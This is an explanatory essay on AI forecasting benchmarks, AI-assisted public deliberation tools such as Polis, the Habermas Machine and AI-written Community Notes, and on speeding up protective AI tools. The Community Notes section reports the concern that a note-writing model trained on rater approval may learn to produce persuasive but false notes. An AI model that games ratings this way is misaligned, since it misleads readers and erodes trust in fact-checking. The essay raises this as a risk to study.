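The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters, described in *ForecastBench* (2024). It uses only questions whose answers are not yet known, so no model can have learned them in training. Each round has 500 questions. A program writes half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Members of the public also took part.

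In ForecastBench's first results, the best models did worse than the superforecasters. By October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. These included entries from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI, whose entry ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also warned that, because the human forecasts dated from 2024, the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that was growing less reliable.

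Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days later, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them as a team. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but teamwork did improve accuracy in Tetlock's research. *Not So Fast* also pointed out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, hardly test geopolitical judgement.

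Good Judgment's more serious objection is that entrants can copy market prices. They can see the market's price for each market question, and an earlier test had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that analyses more than 420,000 forecasts, examines how much entrants add to the price. It uses the Brier Index, which converts scores to a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9, while the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better than the market when tested alone.

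The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. They had no access to news, so the lower score understates what a full system could do without a market. Still, a high rank on market questions doesn't show that a system can forecast something no market covers, and there will seldom be a market on the minister's question about one particular AI model.

### Metaculus's tournaments and Cup

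Metaculus compares bots with its Pros, forecasters it selects from among its best. Both groups answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then combines the best bots into one team and the Pros into another. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results so far:

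| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The margins of error for the first four seasons overlap, so the bots may not have fallen further behind in early 2025. The gain by spring 2026 is much too large to be explained by the margins of error. It also came earlier than Metaculus (2026) projected in February, when it expected AI models to pass the Pros in mid-2027. However, that projection was for models with a standard prompt, and the tournament bots include specialised systems.

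The summer tie was between ten Pros and the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the Pros individually beat every bot. A government that bought an AI forecaster without checking its record might therefore get one worse than the Pros.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and bots compete against each other. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, and another, built on a newer model, came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150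 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup result is compatible with the Pros' tiny lead that summer because the bots faced different human opponents. Hundreds of people entered the Cup, and they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also favoured those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a bot that can check the news every day. Top forecasters already use AI for research, so even the human scores partly reflect its help.

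Some developers point to their profits instead. A co-founder of the startup Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is impressive, but people who lose their stake rarely tell journalists, and a trader can pick the questions where the market looks weakest, which a minister can't do.

### Leaks, easy questions and short horizons

Live tests are slow, so developers also use past-casting. But as Finnveden noted, the outcome can leak in through training data or updated web pages. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem.

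The choice of test dates can leak information too. If a question asks whether a rocket will launch by December and it closes in June, the rocket must have launched. A researcher who spaces the test dates evenly between the question's opening and its resolution therefore hints at the answer. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by choosing dates based on the official deadline, which was set in advance.

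*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several claims that AI had matched or beaten the best humans on past questions, and finds none of them conclusive. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions against a human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). It had scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, which its developers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi later checked informally on different questions and did not reproduce the result. The review is more favorable to AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

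Live tests avoid leaks, but their questions may still be poorly chosen. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticised ForecastBench for including chess players' ratings, and Metaculus's series for including podcast rankings and having only 48 questions that allowed a comparison with people. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders considered the outcome nearly certain. Machines may also have an advantage on questions built from data series, because they can look up more history than a person has time to read.

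Nearly all the evidence concerns short periods. Halawi and colleagues' questions took 42 days on average to resolve, and the Cup covers four months. The Long-Term Future Fund raised the same concern about human forecasters in 2020, and AI systems have not existed in their present form long enough to test their long-range forecasts. Past-casting over decades would need a model trained without information about recent history.

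Forecasts about AI itself have been especially poor, which matters to longtermists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. One possible reason is that forecasters start from a base rate and adjust slightly, which works well in most fields but may fail when progress has no close precedent. The misses may instead amount to one large error, since AI's abilities tend to rise together. Either way, the minister has reason to be wary of low estimates of what next year's models can do.

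### From an accurate forecast to a useful one

Suppose the minister nevertheless has a forecaster as accurate as the Pros. She wants to know whether the new AI model is dangerous, but that question has no resolution criteria. Someone has to replace it with narrower questions, such as whether an attack using the model will cut off power to at least 100,000 people within a year. Each covers only part of what worries her, and a poor choice of questions can mislead her even if the forecasts are good.

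In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described trying an AI forecasting system made by the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7%. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's own schedule left little time for trials, and that people might not bother with a regular nasal spray for a mild illness. Another was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall of more than half might be hard to demonstrate.

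The last reason is about measurement, not whether the project will work. A donor who saw only the 7% might give up on the project partly for the wrong reason. Reading the explanation could help them ask a better question. A written rationale also lets officials with relevant knowledge challenge a particular step. But when a system averages six estimates, the rationale can only partly explain the number, because no single line of reasoning produced it.

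This kind of back-and-forth is practical because AI forecasts are cheap and fast. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. The minister's staff could try dozens of versions of a question in an afternoon. Governments have begun to buy such services. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the startup Mantic has worked for the British government. But much of what a ministry needs to forecast depends on confidential documents, and *AI forecasting in 2026* found no study of how accurate bots are on an organisation's internal questions when they can read its private files.

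The largest gap concerns the effects of policies. The minister wants to compare the risk of an attack if the government restricts the model with the risk if it doesn't. It seems natural to ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each case, and subtract. The difference can point the wrong way, because governments don't restrict models at random. Suppose that secret intelligence about the model is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, and that the true figures are these:

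| Intelligence | Chance that the government restricts | Risk of attack if it restricts | Risk of attack if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Reassuring | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Restriction halves the risk in both rows. But a forecaster who hasn't seen the intelligence knows that if the government restricts the model, it has probably seen something alarming. The correct forecast is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% with a restriction and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2% without one. Both forecasts are accurate, but comparing them makes restriction look harmful.

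One possible remedy, described in Alexander's November article, is to make separate forecasts for each combination of the other factors that matter. Here that means comparing 10% with 20% and 2% with 4%. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for software. The method works only if the list includes the important factors, and a system without access to the intelligence might leave out the most important one. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

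AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions in general than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Causal forecasts are harder to check because, as with the minister's rejected option, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see that decision's true effect. The game is far simpler than a real country, so they mainly hope to learn how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones.

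## AI that helps groups and public bodies deliberate, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies, universities and governments have worked on tools that collect many people's views and look for positions that opposing groups can accept. The tools address questions that even a perfect forecast would leave a minister to decide, such as how much risk the public should bear. They are harder to test than forecasters because no later event reveals the right answer. Researchers have mostly measured whether people endorse the result, but people can endorse something false or unwise.

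### Public input into AI companies' rules

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023), OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would award ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. The winners, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, tried quite different methods. One team asked experts and members of the public to judge how a chatbot should respond in particular cases, and built a stock of precedents, as courts do. Another, Collective Dialogues, used language models to turn a large online discussion into policy guidelines in two weeks. The team said that a similar process in peacemaking could take six months.

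*Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that every guideline the Collective Dialogues team produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. But the team acknowledged at OpenAI's demonstration day that it might have chosen an issue that didn't divide the parties much. A few people in each session thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single consultation may capture views that don't last.

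OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public input into its models. In August 2025, it reported surveying about 1,000 people worldwide. They mostly agreed with its existing rules for model behaviour, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they disagreed.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution, and estimated that about half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution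 that Anthropic's staff had written.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024.

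Most of the money for AI-assisted deliberation has come from outside longtermism. OpenAI's nonprofit has made grants, Google DeepMind developed the best-known AI mediator, and the social network X runs the largest system for AI-written fact-checks. Governments have also run consultations. Longtermist donors have paid for some smaller projects, including prototypes by fellows they fund. A donor can therefore make a difference here only by funding something that these companies and governments would not have built anyway.

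### Polis and its use by governments

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and reports which statements divide the groups and which ones all of them support.

Suppose the minister's consultation on AI models produces one opinion group of 800 people and another of 200. The statement "The government should never restrict a model" gets support from 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, or 76% overall. The statement "Companies should let outsiders test a model before release" gets support from 65% of each group. Polis measures consensus by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the first statement and 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 for the second, so the second ranks higher even though fewer people support it.

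The clearest case of a public decision following a Polis consultation predates today's language models. In 2015, vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers run with the Taiwanese government, used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Participants first split into supporters and opponents of the company, but both sides later supported statements on matters such as insurance and fair competition. Officials took these points into talks with Uber and the taxi companies. In 2016 the government created a new class of licensed taxi that passengers could book through apps, though nobody knows what it would have decided without the consultation.

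By vTaiwan's own count, more than 80% of the 26 issues it had handled by early 2018 led to government action, but this is not independent evidence, and officials were free to ignore the results. In 2023 vTaiwan shared one of OpenAI's grants and ran a Polis consultation on AI, followed by a face-to-face meeting that included the public agencies responsible for AI. The project also consulted an international group, whose members largely agreed that many kinds of stakeholder should have a say in global AI regulation. The group was much more divided about the pursuit of superintelligence and whether to focus on existential risk, according to the team's presentation to OpenAI. Longtermist funders therefore can't assume that such a consultation will support their priorities.

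In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask people in and around the city of Bowling Green what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, a very large turnout for a local consultation, and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise them. The results went into a long-term plan, so any effect on what the county builds may take years to appear.

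The British government has built a tool called Consult, which sorts written responses to public consultations by theme. Its first live use, in 2025, was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which had drawn more than 2,000 responses. Officials also analysed the responses themselves, and the government reported that their results were nearly identical to Consult's. This is good evidence that Consult can save officials time, but not that it changed the decision, since they would have found the same themes without it.

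### The Habermas Machine

Polis leaves the writing to participants. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement for the whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
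2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
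6. Each person privately criticises the chosen statement. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, the participants rank those, and they then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time. Suppose five people rank three options for the voting age. Two want to lower it now, would accept a trial in local elections as their second choice, and like keeping it at 18 least. Two others have the opposite order, and the fifth puts the trial first. The trial wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though only one person ranked it first. The method also stops several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

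The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom took part through an online research platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

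The human mediators were motivated amateurs, and a professional might have done better. The comparison also left out the critique stage. Tessler and colleagues tested that stage separately and found that people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, people ranked revisions that used their criticisms above statements the machine generated without those criticisms, so their preference for revised statements was not just a reaction to the extra effort they had put in.

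The machine also brought people's own opinions somewhat closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation. In a group of five, each person who joins the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one person switching in every five groups. Groups whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator didn't converge. However, groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

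A machine designed to write statements that people approve of could do so by favoring the majority's opinions. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by measuring how closely the wording of each group statement matched the opinions on each side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

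The most realistic test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, that met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements from the machine caused these shifts. But the assembly lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding usual at such events, and the machine doesn't check facts. If several people in the minister's consultation wrongly believe that a foreign rival already sells an equivalent model, the group statement may repeat the error.

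The minister would also need the machine to work with several hundred people, but the experiments used groups of about five. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of the same team suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. They warn that seeking a very large group's endorsement directly might produce short, bland statements. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would give them less influence.

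AI-assisted deliberation is also limited by participants' time and willingness to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI reduces the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. The study didn't show them what an AI mediator can produce. Still, if sceptics stay away, a consultation about AI will miss some of the people whose objections matter most.

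### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, which began in 2021 on Twitter, now X, applies a similar idea to claims of fact. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past. This way of selecting statements is called bridging.

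The algorithm scores ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0 and tries to explain each one with a formula, given by Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favourable ratings are in general. The rater term i_u is higher for people who call most notes helpful, so their approval counts for less. The last term, f_u × f_n, is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when a left-leaning person rates a note that appeals to the left, and negative when a right-leaning person rates the same note. The note term i_n is the appeal that the other terms don't account for, and the algorithm uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

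Suppose eight left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and two right-leaning raters (f_u = +1) rate two notes. The baseline is 0.5, and no rater is unusually generous or harsh, so i_u is zero for everyone.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint, f_n | Helpfulness score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
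| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Both notes have 80% approval, so a simple vote would treat them equally. But viewpoint alone explains every rating of note A, so its helpfulness score is 0. With that score, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the left-leaning raters and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right-leaning ones. Note B averages 0.75 on the left and 1 on the right. Viewpoint can explain the small gap between these averages but not why both are so high, so note B gets a helpfulness score of 0.375. If the threshold for showing a note were 0.3, only note B would appear.

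The real algorithm estimates all these terms together from a huge number of ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It also pulls scores toward zero when there is little evidence, and in practice X shows a note only after it has about ten ratings.

### AI-written notes

Good notes take effort to write, and many arrive after a post has spread. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people while only people rate them. They argued that the public trusts Community Notes because of who rates the notes, so it could still trust notes written by AI. They also proposed using the ratings to train a model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The note-writing model would then learn to produce drafts with high predicted helpfulness scores. This is much like the simulated election in the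 Habermas Machine.

They recognized that a model trained to get good ratings may learn to write persuasive but false notes if helpfulness and accuracy are not perfectly correlated. AI could also write more notes than volunteers have time to rate, or discourage people from writing their own.

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, that share had reached half, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

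*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the most informative outside test. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their system wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller for raters closer to either political extreme, and it declined faster on the right. The paper's estimates imply that it almost disappeared for raters with a viewpoint score of +0.5 (scores above +0.15 count as right-leaning).

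X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and they collected more ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

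Raters praised the AI notes more often than the human notes for good sources and neutral language. They also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, typically because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Critical raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%), so the AI's advantage seems to come from sourcing and tone. The study did not independently check whether the AI notes were more accurate.

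*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures, which come from the Community Notes team itself. The team's AI writer uses two versions of the Grok language model, one of them trained on what people had previously found helpful. Other models filter out drafts that look unlikely to succeed, and the system deletes its own notes if their early ratings are poor. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where someone else had also proposed one.

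Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to human ones. The daily number of notes that X shows rose by 86% between the launch of AI writers and September 2026, and 42% of posts with a helpful note in June had notes only from AI. But their figures also suggest that people are writing fewer successful notes. If X showed 100 notes a day before the launch, it would now show 186, and people would write at most 48% of these, or about 89, if the June share still holds. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different months, and human output may have fallen for other reasons. Still, the estimate is compatible with the loss of human effort that Li and colleagues feared.

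Indicator objects that Community Notes was supposed to give ordinary users power over fact-checking, but a tiny group of bot operators now has much of it. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, answered that people clearly value the AI notes. Raters still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only among those proposed, and one company's system now proposes a large share. This matters beyond X because a later proposal would attach similar notes to almost everything people read online.

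### Is agreement a good guide?

The obvious objection to all these tools is that people can agree on something false. If both political camps share a misconception, a note that repeats it can score high. A true note will score low if one camp hates it, so the algorithm would reject Note A in the example above even if it were the accurate one.

A study by Allen and co-authors, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This is reassuring about the notes that people see, but the study doesn't show how many accurate notes never appeared, and it predates AI writers. People who disagree about politics may both reject a poorly sourced note, so their agreement is useful evidence of a note's accuracy. It will be weaker evidence once a system has been trained to write notes that both sides like. Independent experts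 could show whether this is happening by regularly checking a random sample of AI notes, which would be cheap compared with running the system.

The Habermas Machine can be defended differently. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a paper by its developers, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing it deeply. On this view, a group statement is a starting point for a vote or a negotiation, and it can record where people still disagree. This is a good defence when the question is mainly about values. For example, how much risk the public should accept from a new AI model has no ground truth that a consultation could get wrong. But people's answers may depend on whether they believe a foreign rival already sells an equivalent model, which is a question of fact.

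Some critics think consensus is the wrong aim even for questions of value. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation should not be steered toward agreement. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people lose something when they can't meet and build trust.

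One of OpenAI's grant teams, Generative Social Choice, developed a method that represents a group's views with several statements instead of one. Suppose the minister wants five statements to represent 100 people, or one for every 20. If any 20 of them could all support the same statement, the method must include a statement that at least one of them likes. A language model searches for statements that could unite such groups and predicts who would approve of them. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model does both well. The minister would get a fairer picture of the disagreement, but she would still have to resolve it.

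Better information could also help. Ireland's citizens' assemblies hear from experts before they deliberate, and the Habermas Machine's developers suggest that participants could consult an AI expert during the process. This might prevent the error about the foreign rival from spreading. But several hundred people would then rely on the same adviser, and a mistake or slant in its answers could lead them to agree while appearing to have reached their views independently.

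## March 2025: bringing protective AI tools forward in time

Donors can fund tools that nobody else would build, and they can also get useful tools built sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued for speeding up such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They wrote that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, but that some applications of AI could help people get through it. They wanted far more of the people who work on existential risk to build those applications. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society can prepare for very advanced AI, published the essay on 14 March 2025.

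### Three clusters of tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt grouped the most promising applications by what people must do to handle a danger. They have to see it coming and think of possible responses, agree on one, and carry it out.

Epistemic applications help people understand their situation and reason about it. Suppose two countries each believe the other is months away from a decisive lead in AI, and each cuts its safety testing to keep up. The essay suggests that a forecasting system with a strong record, trusted by both sides, could bring their expectations closer together. If the system forecast that both countries were years away from such a lead, each would have less reason to hurry, and either would be less likely to release a model it can't control.

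Coordination-enabling applications help when everyone would accept an agreement but nobody trusts the others to keep it. A state might promise another not to train a certain kind of model, yet refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Vaintrob discussed this case with her colleague Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast, where she imagined an AI inspector that the second state has built and trusts. The first state would show the inspector everything, and the inspector would report only whether that state was keeping its promise. A reset would then wipe what it had learned. If this worked, both states could slow down and have more time to make their models safe. She accepted that verification remains a problem.

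Each risk-targeted application deals with one known danger. For example, AI could help screen for attempts to synthesise a new pandemic virus, and could spot an outbreak early enough for health officials to contain it. Vaintrob called this category a "cop-out cluster", since it can include almost anything that helps with a particular risk.

The essay doesn't treat these clusters as definitive. It also warns that coordination tools could help a small clique hold power, or make threats more credible and so encourage extortion.

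### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected the market to supply most valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, and found it hard to imagine anyone moving an important one forward by decades. But markets take time to respond, and money and talent are flowing into AI because there are more opportunities than people pursuing them. Extra effort on one application should therefore bring it forward somewhat. The gain may be only weeks or months for a lucrative or fashionable product, but it could be many months or even years for a tool that is hard to envision or that few customers will pay for.

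They then argued that small gains in time can matter a lot while AI is improving quickly. A tool based on the latest models may be much more capable than one that is a few months behind. A modest effort could also make a protection arrive before the danger it guards against, rather than after it.

Here is an illustration with invented dates. In month 24, an AI model becomes able to find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. In month 30, a protective tool becomes able to repair such flaws before attackers can use them. For six months, attackers have the advantage. If someone speeds up the repair tool by nine months, it arrives in month 21, and power companies have three months to fix their software before the danger begins. A six-month gap has become a three-month lead. The result depends on several assumptions:

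| What happens | Risky capability arrives | Protective tool in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up the tool | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6-month gap |
| A donor speeds it up by 9 months | Month 24 | Month 21 | 3-month lead |
| A company drops its own version in response, which cancels 5 of the 9 months | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2-month gap |
| The tool is ready in month 21, but power companies take 5 months to adopt it | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2-month gap |
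| The donor's work also brings the risky capability forward by 4 months | Month 20 | Month 21 | 1-month gap |

The last case is a concern here because a system must find a flaw before repairing it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognised that training a system to do well on one task can improve its performance on others. They preferred measures of success that cause less of this spillover.

Speeding up a protective tool can help even if it still arrives after the threat. If attackers have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each month without the tool, a six-month gap carries a risk of about 5.9% and a two-month gap about 2%.

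In practice, nobody knows the dates. If the tool will be late by anywhere from zero to 18 months, with every delay equally likely, speeding it up by nine months would give it a 50% chance of arriving in time, and speeding it up by one month would give it about a 6% chance. The essay's claim that "even small speed-ups could be crucial" is therefore true, but a small speed-up usually offers a small chance of a large benefit. A donor would need some reason to think the tool will be only slightly late before expecting more.

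Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt noted that people may also need a capability early enough to build other systems on top of it, so arriving first may not be enough. For example, a three-month lead is of limited use to a power company that needs a year to replace its control software.

### How to speed up a tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt looked at what goes into an AI application, from the underlying model to the finished product, and identified four places where people could usefully intervene. They mostly left out learning algorithms and model architectures, because advances there tend to improve AI in general.

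One way to bring these tools forward is to produce the data they need, including ways to grade a system's work. For a tool that helps people avoid bad decisions, someone could collect many examples of decisions with the mistakes identified. Researchers could help automate their field by saving their working notes and conversations as well as their finished papers. Good benchmarks also help, especially if automatic grading lets a system practise at great speed, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. On the podcast, Vaintrob suggested training forecasters on dated records of obscure events, such as developments in a small city, which would reduce past-casting's problems with leaked outcomes and entangled events.

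Developers can also build scaffolding around a model or train it further for a particular task. Vaintrob recalled research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, that found such improvements could help as much as increasing the computing power used for a model's initial training five- to 30-fold. Even a temporary advantage could matter if it came at a critical time. Metaculus later estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress in forecasting, which suggests that the speed-up in the illustration is plausible, at least for forecasting tools.

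A third lever is computing power, or compute. As AI systems take over more research, the rate of progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much compute it receives. A company could then change its research priorities about as easily as it changes its spending. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted company leaders and governments to decide in advance which protective applications should get a large share. This lever could become the most powerful of the four, but a few organisations control it, and outsiders can only try to persuade them.

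The remaining way to speed things up is to remove whatever keeps people from using a tool that already works. A ministry may need a simpler interface, better privacy protection or a supplier it trusts. Vaintrob thought that models often have an ability for months before anyone turns it into a usable product, and that closing this gap requires no advance in AI itself. She expected outsiders to have more room to contribute where the benefits are spread across the public, or where the users are officials who don't spend much on technology.

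Funders can use these levers indirectly, for example by offering a prize for a better benchmark or promising to pay the developer of a fact-checker once enough people use it. The best choice depends on what is holding the tool back and how soon people will need it. A large new dataset, for instance, may take too long to help with a problem expected next year.

### The advice and the objections

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advised people in the field to shift effort toward useful AI applications now, either by starting new projects or by automating parts of their existing work. They suggested beginning with tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs.

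People should also plan for a world in which AI makes thinking abundant. A negotiating team could have AI explore thousands of possible agreements and estimate how each potential coalition would react, which would take human staff far too long. A contact-tracing app could give each user personal advice about infection risks. Some current work will then lose its value. On the podcast, Vaintrob compared doing such work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

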